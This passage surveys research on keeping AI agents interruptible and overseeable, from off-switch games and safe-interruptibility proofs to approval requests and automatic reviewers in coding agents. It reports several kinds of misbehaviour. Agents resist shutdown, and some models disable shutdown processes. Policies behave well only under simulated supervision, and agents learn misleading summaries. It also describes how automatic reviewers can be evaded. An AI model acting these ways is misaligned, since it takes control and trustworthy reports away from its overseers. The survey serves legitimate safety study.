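The theorem also allows a bad outcome in which the agent acts without asking and the human doesn't check. Suppose an unsafe action loses 50, and asking and checking lose 0.1 each. If the agent asks and the human checks, the total loss is 0.2. If neither does, the loss is 50, but neither can reduce it alone, because the loss rises to 50.1 if only one of them changes. This outcome is not very stable, since asking becomes worthwhile once the human checks more than one time in 500, but the agent has no reason to ask if the human has stopped checking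 altogether.

### Two tests with artificial supervisors

In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid before the researchers placed lava at three points on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the agent's goal, and corrected it by choosing a safe move at random. The agent and the human learned separately from the shared reward, with the penalties of 50 and 0.1 used above. About 15% of early runs ended in a violation, and none did after 2,500 rounds of training. The agent asked and the human checked about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end, mostly near the lava.

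The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks in which an instruction leaves out something important, such as which guests should get access to a smart lock. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the human supervisor, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. On average over ten training runs, the agent asked 99.4% of the time in risky states, and the supervisor checked 99.8% of the time. In safe states, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The average reward on the test tasks rose from about −20 to +8.4.

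This is good evidence that two separately trained models can learn to coordinate their questions and checks, but much weaker evidence about human control. The supervisor was a language model with the same reward as the agent, and in these tasks the step was always safe when the agent asked and the supervisor checked. The experiment therefore couldn't test what happens when the supervisor checks and gives the wrong answer.

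### What the human knows, what the agents believe and what asking takes

In most of these games, the human knows what each action is worth and errs only at random. When several agents ask the same person, one error can affect them all. The two industrial robots get 3 for certain if both take α. If both ask a human who is right 90% of the time, they get 4 with 90% probability and 1 with 10% probability. The average is higher, at 3.7, but a designer who has to avoid the worst result might let only one robot ask, or have a different person answer each robot.

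The model of Dable-Heath and colleagues also gives both agents the same beliefs. Suppose instead that agent 1 is 90% sure they are in game 1 and agent 2 is 90% sure they are in game 2. Each then thinks α is its own right action. If the human is right 90% of the time, neither agent finds asking worthwhile. They get 3, although it would be worth 3.7 if both asked. Their disagreement means at least one of them is badly wrong, but neither takes it as a reason to consult the human. Agrawal and colleagues let agents hold different beliefs, but assume each agent knows what the other believes. Real teams would need some way to share their beliefs and act on what they learn.

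The basic off-switch game has no penalty for asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) tests how far corrigibility depends on this and on two other assumptions, that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues credit the paper with showing that the original results require feedback without a penalty. In the first example, waiting for a human who is right 80% of the time gains 1.36 over acting, so any larger penalty for waiting removes the incentive to wait. With two robots and a human who is right 90% of the time, each question adds only 0.35. The Oversight Game does penalize questions, but by a fixed amount that doesn't grow while teammates wait.

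In a game with later rounds, an agent that is switched off loses the chance to learn and act in them. Suppose those rounds are worth F, and the human judges the present action perfectly but ignores the future. Acting is worth 2.8 + F. Waiting is worth 6 + 0.6F, because there is a 40% chance that the human switches the agent off. The agent therefore acts if F is above 8. This is correct given the payoffs, since the human would be giving up a future worth more than the harm from one bad action. But the agent relies on its own estimate of F, and an agent that overestimates its future usefulness will resist shutdown when it should accept it.

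### Deference as part of the objective

Designers can avoid relying on uncertainty by rewarding deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: to wait for the human, to keep the off-switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and to do the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum,

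U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

U₁ is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. If the task's utility always lies between −B and B, one of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B · α₅.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the agent then always waits, no matter what it knows that the human doesn't or how often the human is wrong. The designer has to know an upper limit on what the agent could gain by not waiting, just as setting a penalty large enough to enforce a user's rule requires knowing a limit on what the agent could gain by breaking that rule.

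In the first example, suppose the agent gains *w* for waiting and loses *w* for acting or switching itself off, in addition to the payoff from the task. Waiting is then worth 9.2p − 3.2 + w and acting is worth 2.8 − w. With any *w* above 3, the agent waits even for a human who is always wrong. The human keeps control at any level of reliability, but below about 65% the expected task payoff is lower than if the agent had acted alone. At 50%, it is 1.4 instead of 2.8, and below about 35% it is negative, so switching the agent off would have been better.

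Nayebi recognises this and proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions: the human must stop every action that they expect to be worse than switching the agent off, and switching it off must not itself be harmful on average. The first assumption requires much of the human reliability that the method was supposed to do without, although it is needed only to guarantee the benefit, not control.

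Nayebi also proves a theorem that extends the guarantee to long tasks and to goals that the agent has learned imperfectly, but its conditions are very strict. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward available in one step and γ is again the weight of a reward one step later. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, which is less than a quarter of M, so the conditions hold only if γ is below 1/9. A planner with such a low γ gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of agent that carries out long tasks. Overman and Bayati, for comparison, trained their gridworld agent with a γ of 0.99.

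A reward for deference can remove the bad equilibrium between the two cyber-defence systems. If each system gains more than 0.5 for waiting and loses the same amount for acting, waiting is better for it even when the other acts, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait. But each system would then ask its human before every action, including harmless ones, and do nothing until the human replied.

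## Interrupting one agent in a team that learns together

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If people often interrupt it in a certain place, it earns less reward there and may learn to stay away, even if it accepts every interruption. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that avoid this problem. They assume that people can always interrupt the agent, whereas Dable-Heath and colleagues' agents chose whether to involve a human.

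In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Trips are therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it that fetching boxes is less valuable than sorting them.

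### The policy the agent would have learned anyway

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions by three things. The function I(h) is part of the agent and gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that an interruption should begin after the history *h*, which includes any stop signal from a person. The policy π_INT determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. The number θ, between 0 and 1, scales that probability down, so the agent switches to π_INT with probability θ · I(h). An agent with its own policy π then takes action *a* with probability

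θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is some sequence of values of θ rising to 1 for which

V(π*) − V(π) → 0.

Here π* is the best policy for the task without interruptions. Both values measure how well a policy does from the situations the interrupted agent has reached, if there are no further interruptions. The agent may therefore make mistakes early on, but it must eventually act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

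θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same point might never find out what lies beyond it. One sequence that meets the requirement is θ = 1 − c/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would ignore about 14% of interruptions after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. A smaller *c* makes it respond more reliably, but it then explores more slowly if people interrupt it often. The proof thus takes away a little of the user control that the method is meant to protect.

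### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), the estimated total reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target. If the step brought reward *r* and led to state *s′*, the targets are

- **Q-learning:** r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
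- **Sarsa:** r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot is outside, where it can carry a box in for a reward of 1 or return with nothing. A person who shuts it down forces it to return. Ignoring γ, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, the value of the best action available there, however often it rains. Sarsa averages over the actions that follow, including forced ones, and gives going outside a value of 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so only the Sarsa robot stays inside.

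Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action a′ in its update from the agent's own policy, even if a person has forced a different action. Both results depend on what the agent records. If an interrupted robot recorded that it had tried to carry a box and received no reward, Q-learning would undervalue the trip too.

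*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other algorithms and found that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it optimises. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, adapt to interruptions. In one test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor aborted the real task if the agent's policy exploited the flaw in a simulation. The evolved policy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor kept catching it, so it earned less reward but revealed the flaw.

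Ignoring interruptions can also do harm. In another of their tests, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off-switch alone also picked up the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their actions, including damage to themselves.

### A driver who no longer dares to brake

In a team, an agent can learn from interruptions that happen only to others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Bob never takes over from his car, but Adam often takes over from his and brakes, unless Bob's car is so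 close that Adam fears a collision.

The following invented rewards for Bob's car, per minute, show what happens.

| Bob's car | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 10 | 4 |
| Follows closely | 9 | −50 |

Without interruptions, Bob's car should keep its distance, because that earns 10 per minute and following closely earns 9. But if Adam brakes in 30% of the minutes when he has room, keeping a distance earns only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. Following closely still earns 9, because Adam then doesn't dare to brake. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely if Adam brakes in more than one in six of the minutes when he has room.

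Adam's brake still works, but he can no longer use it safely, even when he sees snow ahead. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. With Q-learning, the actions that a person forces on Bob's own car don't affect what it learns, but the car still learns from Adam's braking because that braking is part of the traffic around it.

### A definition for teams

The single-agent definition compares the learned policy with the best one. In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together may never settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by the learning process instead of its end point. For every way of interrupting the agents, it requires that

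1. some sequence of θ rising to 1 still lets the team try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often;
2. for each agent *i*, P(next Qᵢ | all current tables, state, action, θ) = P(next Qᵢ | all current tables, state, action).

The second condition means that, given the state, the action and what the agents have learned so far, the chance of interruption does not affect what an agent learns from the step. This guarantee is weaker than the single-agent version. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, and if a team could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may push it towards one of them.

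Whether a team meets the definition depends on what its agents observe. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, meaning one whose updates don't depend on θ, such as Q-learning. If Bob's car learned this way, it would store the four numbers in the table separately. When Adam braked more often, Bob's car would get more examples of the right-hand column, but the 10 on the left wouldn't change.

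That protects the values but not necessarily the behaviour. Bob's car still has to predict what Adam's car will do. If it predicts from past driving, it will predict braking in 30% of minutes and follow closely again. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the definition would have to cover such predictions too.

Joint tables also grow quickly. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations in every state. Many systems therefore use independent learners, which record only their own actions. However, independent Q-learners provably do not satisfy the definition, even in a game with a single state.

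In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to play 1, so it plays 0 only when it explores at random and nobody interrupts it. If agent A plays 0, its chance of a point is (ε/2) · (1 − θ), where ε is the rate of exploration and θ is the probability of an interruption. With ε at 0.2, this chance is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. A observes only that playing 0 now earns a point less often, and cannot tell whether B's preference has changed or a person has interrupted B.

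Independent learners therefore need to know when someone has interrupted a teammate. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every agent a signal at the end of any step in which someone in the team was interrupted, so that all the agents discard that step before learning. They prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy the definition. In the example, Bob's car would discard the minutes in which Adam took over. The remaining rewards would be 10 for keeping its distance and 9 for following closely, so it would learn to keep its distance.

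### What discarding experience leaves out

Deleting data can create a new bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which both papers cite, gives a counterexample with a safe action worth ½ and a risky action worth ⅓ on average. The risky action's average is lower because it sometimes leads to a result worth ⅔ and sometimes to a bad state. If a person interrupts whenever the agent enters the bad state, and the agent deletes the whole episode, only the good results remain. The risky action then appears to be worth ⅔, so the agent chooses it and gets interrupted more often than before.

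El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by deleting only the interrupted step, which keeps the record of the move into the bad state. Their proof also assumes that, given the state and all the agents' actions, an interruption carries no further information about the outcome. People often break that assumption because they interrupt when they notice something the agents have missed.

Suppose one minute in ten is icy, and Adam can see the ice but the cars' sensors can't. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and loses 80 on ice, so it averages 1, while driving slowly always earns 3. If Adam takes over in every icy minute and the cars discard those minutes, driving fast appears to earn 10. The cars learn to drive fast, although without interruptions they would have learned to drive slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues say interruptions are meant to let people react to things the designers left out of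 the model, and the method fails here in just such a case.

The share of discarded data also grows with team size. If people interrupt each agent independently in 10% of steps, a team of ten keeps 35% of its experience and a team of fifty keeps 0.5%.

Endless exploration is another strong condition because the cars must keep trying every combination of actions, including braking with another car close behind. That is possible in a simulator but not on a road. The proofs cover agents that store values in tables and fully observe a finite number of states. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks as an open question and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions create. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee as specific to certain algorithms and true only in the limit.

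Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only what the agents learn. It doesn't stop Adam from braking too late or for no good reason, and it doesn't make the car prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people switch off at two every night. It should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it has no reason to if it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it. They suggest that this problem may need a completely different solution.

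In a team, the same gap affects the agents that keep running. If Bob's car discards every minute in which Adam was driving, it learns nothing about how to follow him when he drives. People keep a brake because they expect to use it, so the car will need that experience.

### Keeping the interruption in memory

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly one simulated drone through traffic while a supervisor occasionally took over. The network has a memory because its sensors give incomplete information. They kept the interrupted steps in the training. During an override, the network gets no credit or blame for actions it proposed but did not carry out, though its memory and its estimates of future reward continue to update.

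In one study, a safe override could still lead to an unsafe return of control. With a standard network, 15% of flights ended in a collision after the supervisor handed back control, although none of the same flights did without an override. Clearing the network's memory at the handover made collisions more common because it also erased useful information about the traffic. Networks that received the action they had proposed and a signal that it had been replaced reduced collisions to 4–6% of flights. When a person did the overriding, in 40 flights per network, the share of flights that failed because of the override fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

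The signal resembles the one that El Mhamdi and colleagues give to independent learners, but here the network uses it to interpret interruptions rather than discard them. This improves the drone's behaviour after an interruption but does not guarantee that it is indifferent to being interrupted. Its estimates of future reward include what happens during overrides, so it could still learn to avoid them. The tests used a two-dimensional simulation with one human operator and no learning teammates.

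### Interventions that are meant to teach

Much current work on robots treats human takeovers as something to learn from. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems that store a person's corrections as training examples, and proposes an agent that learns when to step in and what correction to make, with human takeover as a backup. Leaving a takeover out of training makes sense if the person carried the robot in from the rain, but not if they showed it how to grip a box. These two cases look the same in a log that records only that someone took over.

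Intervening on one agent can also guide the whole team. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one agent an additional goal and rely on its influence over the others to bring them to a preferred stable pattern of behavior. In one example, a single vehicle yields at a busy junction so that the cars around it can coordinate. They report that the method worked in simulated movement tasks and in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The method deliberately uses the same influence that made Bob's car follow too closely. Whoever chooses the goal therefore also affects what the other agents learn, and those agents' users may not know about it.

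*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) uses "safely interruptible" differently, to mean a language-model agent that accepts a partner's helpful suggestions and resists misleading ones. The training method penalises the agent when its response differs from the one it would give if a prompt told it that the suggestion wouldn't help. A partner can then influence the agent but not control it, so the method suits discussions better than emergency stops.

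Language-model agents can also mishandle an interruption even when they aren't being trained further, because earlier messages remain in their working text. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tried removing outdated material for a whole team. When a monitor detected trouble in a game about shared resources, it returned the agents to their last discussion, and they had no knowledge of the reset. In a detective game, the monitor restarted play from the beginning, and success rose by up to 10 percentage points. As with discarded experiences, a team that doesn't know about the reset cannot learn from whatever caused it.

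Teammates may also directly obstruct an attempt to stop an agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all the models tested acted to protect themselves or another model, in some cases by disabling a shutdown process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, but describes practices for multi-agent systems as still being researched.

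## Approval requests in language-model agents

In the interruption experiments, supervisors had to notice a problem and step in. Many language-model agents instead pause before running a command, sending an email or making a payment, show the user what they are about to do, and wait for a yes or no. By late 2026, several developers had replaced most of these approval requests with automatic checks because users approved nearly all the requests, including dangerous ones.

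### What the user sees and can still undo

Suppose Ana asks an agent to organise a two-day trip for her team. The agent has to compare venues, pay a deposit and email the guests, and it can involve her at four points.

| Design | What Ana sees | What she can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Plan agreed at the start | The intended steps, before the agent knows what it will find | Everything, because nothing has happened yet |
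| Approval before an action | One proposed action, such as paying the deposit | That action, but not always the earlier ones |
| Escalation on a warning sign | Only actions that a rule or a second model has flagged | The flagged action; the others have already gone ahead |
| Review afterwards | The result and a record of the steps | Draft programmes and cancellable bookings, but not sent emails or a non-refundable deposit |

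Most products combine these designs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser at any time, approve or refuse irreversible actions, and read a summary at the end.

In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which design applies depends partly on whether an action can be undone. The agent can edit files in the project folder without asking, because programmers keep earlier versions and can reverse the edits. A second model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence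 its decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. This works like a refusal in AtomicOrchid, except that no person issues it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides, or the run ends if no user is available.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of an automatic reviewer with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three, whereas without the reviewer users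 would have had to answer all 720 requests.

An approval can also cover more than one action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Rejecting an action is often less useful, because it doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Four of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when Magentic-UI asked for approval. Some newer tools allow this, such as LangChain's software for building agents, which lets the user approve, edit or reject each action.

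In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows that use language models on the automation platform n8n and found that approval steps were relatively uncommon. The workflows are templates that people can adapt, so companies may add approvals before using them.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The higher rejection rate suggests that they read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more choices that a user might prefer to make differently.

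A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, and most requests in Claude Code are probably harmless too. A better test is whether people refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

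The testers added very little to the automatic check, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed. If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the check alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone in charge of a live database would probably read approval requests more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users choose the mode themselves, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they do in each.

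Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, although testers who hurried may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. In Yan's experiment, participants likewise approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead, although no participant saw more than 18 requests.

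Users also avoid requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 report from Anthropic, found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary of the report. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. But the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more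 mistakes, because people who approve each action can refuse it at that point and seldom need to interrupt.

Task difficulty also matters. The software company Cosmic reports from the same data that, on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Much of the interaction between agent and user therefore depends on the agent recognising when it needs help.

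### Finding mistakes in finished work

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards faces fewer interruptions but has much more to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once and could use all its controls. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The aquarium task had no dangerous or irreversible steps, so requiring approval for risky actions would not have caught the mistake.

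The second study compared three types of summary of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task. Each type was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to judge whether the steps make sense but harder to see whether the agent carried them out correctly.

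For the third study, the researchers added the list to Magentic-UI's full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But when they missed one, they were more confident with the new display that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

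Going by the published averages, participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from their rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, and this may have reassured people. With 12 participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, participants missed almost half of the wrong answers, even though they knew they were looking for errors and spent about four minutes on each answer.

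### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Users must judge each of the agent's actions and keep track of its plan while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces material faster than they can read it, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests. As the agent takes over more of the work, users also get less practice at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar pattern in industrial control an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to handle failures as the automatic system improves.

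Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user's quick approvals reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details, making its mistakes harder to find.

Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention falls during a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. It includes developers' accounts of their own work and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect on training as potential.

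They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, which requires them to follow a plan as it unfolds. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests some adaptation, but nobody has shown that these interruptions make up for the approvals those users no longer give. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer display made people faster and more confident without helping them find more errors.

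Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including breaks, regular practice without the agent, and asking users to write down their own decision before they see the agent's. An organisation could also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. This would be more informative than an approval rate because it shows how often reviewers refuse when they should. But managers could use the scores to rate employees, and reviewers who know about the planted errors may learn to look only for those.

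### Asking about ten actions instead of a hundred

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of them harmful, and a reviewer who has to review all 100 catches 30% of the harmful ones, or 0.6 on average. If the same reviewer sees only the ten riskiest actions, which include 1.6 of the harmful ones on average, and catches 80% of those, the reviewer stops 1.28 harmful actions on average, more than twice as many.

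| Actions shown | Harmful actions among them | Share caught | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Ten riskiest | 1.6 | 80% | 1.28 |
| Ten riskiest, but attention does not improve | 1.6 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Ten riskiest, but the ranking is poor | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 |

The example assumes that the reviewer pays much more attention when there are fewer requests, and that someone can rank the actions by risk before they happen. If either assumption fails, the shorter list can be worse than the full one. With the ranking in the example, the shorter list is better only if the reviewer catches more than 37.5% of the harmful actions on it. If the reviewer catches 80%, the shorter list is better only if its ten actions include more than 0.75 harmful actions on average.

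Shorter sessions improved reviewers' attention much less in Anthropic's test than in the example. Reviewers in the test caught 5% of harmful actions in a long session and 17% in a short one. At those rates, asking about all 100 actions would stop 0.1 harmful ones on average, and asking about only the ten riskiest would stop 0.27. Making fewer requests helps, but most harmful actions still get through. The requests would also have to make the danger clearer, for instance by stating which files a command would delete.

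The evidence on ranking is better. OpenAI's reviewer rejected the agent's action in 90.3% of artificial test cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's check did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had written "clean up the PR" but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history.

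A ranking can also miss the worst cases. In the example, all harmful actions count equally, but on average 0.4 of them fall outside the ten that the reviewer sees. If the missed actions do more than about 6.7 times as much damage as the others, asking about all 100 actions prevents more damage than asking about ten, even if the reviewer then catches only 30% of the harmful ones. An attacker also has good reason to make a harmful action look routine. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

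Approval requests also let people control things other than harm. A user may want to read each email an agent sends in her name, even if none would do any damage, but ranking actions by risk would put those emails near the bottom. And if she hears from the agent only three times during a long job, she may understand too little of what it has done to answer well.

If developers make agents ask for approval of everything, many users will switch the requests off or write rules that allow nearly any command. A few requests that users leave on protect them better than many that they bypass. Anthropic similarly considers its automatic check better than no checks, but says it may be worse than a person who reads every request carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

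Developers have mostly chosen fewer approval requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding tool Cursor now uses such a check by default for new users. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once.

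### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, makes selective approval requests a general principle. People should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Developers can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Autonomy is then a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argued for their scale of user roles, but the decision depends on the agent's record.

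Bengio and colleagues cite Singapore's governance framework, which lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. In Ana's case, the agent could compare venues freely, ask before paying the deposit and ask again if a venue suddenly requested payment to a different account. Her limits would cover emails sent in her name. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, had a further control for sensitive sites such as email, where it worked only while the user was actively watching.

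Reversibility is often easier to judge than risk. Ana's agent may not know whether a venue is trustworthy, but it can check whether the booking allows cancellation. If it does, a review the next day may be enough, provided someone does it before the cancellation period ends.

An agent's good record is weaker evidence than it looks when failures are rare. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The agent has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 actions without one. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 actions in a row without a disaster. Even that record would be weak evidence about a new version of the model or a different kind of task.

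Approval records may also understate how often an agent proposes harmful actions. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they will refuse about three. Counting refusals would then put the rate of harmful proposals at 0.3% instead of 2%. A company that gives agents more autonomy based on their approval records should therefore check the outcomes of a sample of approved actions as well as the approval rate.

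Developers face the same problem when they test their automatic checks. OpenAI and Cursor both found too few dangerous actions in ordinary use, so they added artificial ones. The artificial cases help less with unexpected failures than with expected ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes a stricter condition for giving an agent more authority. There should be evidence that people can detect its failures, recover from them and take control. A takeover button doesn't prove that they can. Under this condition, an agent with a perfect record would still need approval for an irreversible action.

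### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic recommendations.

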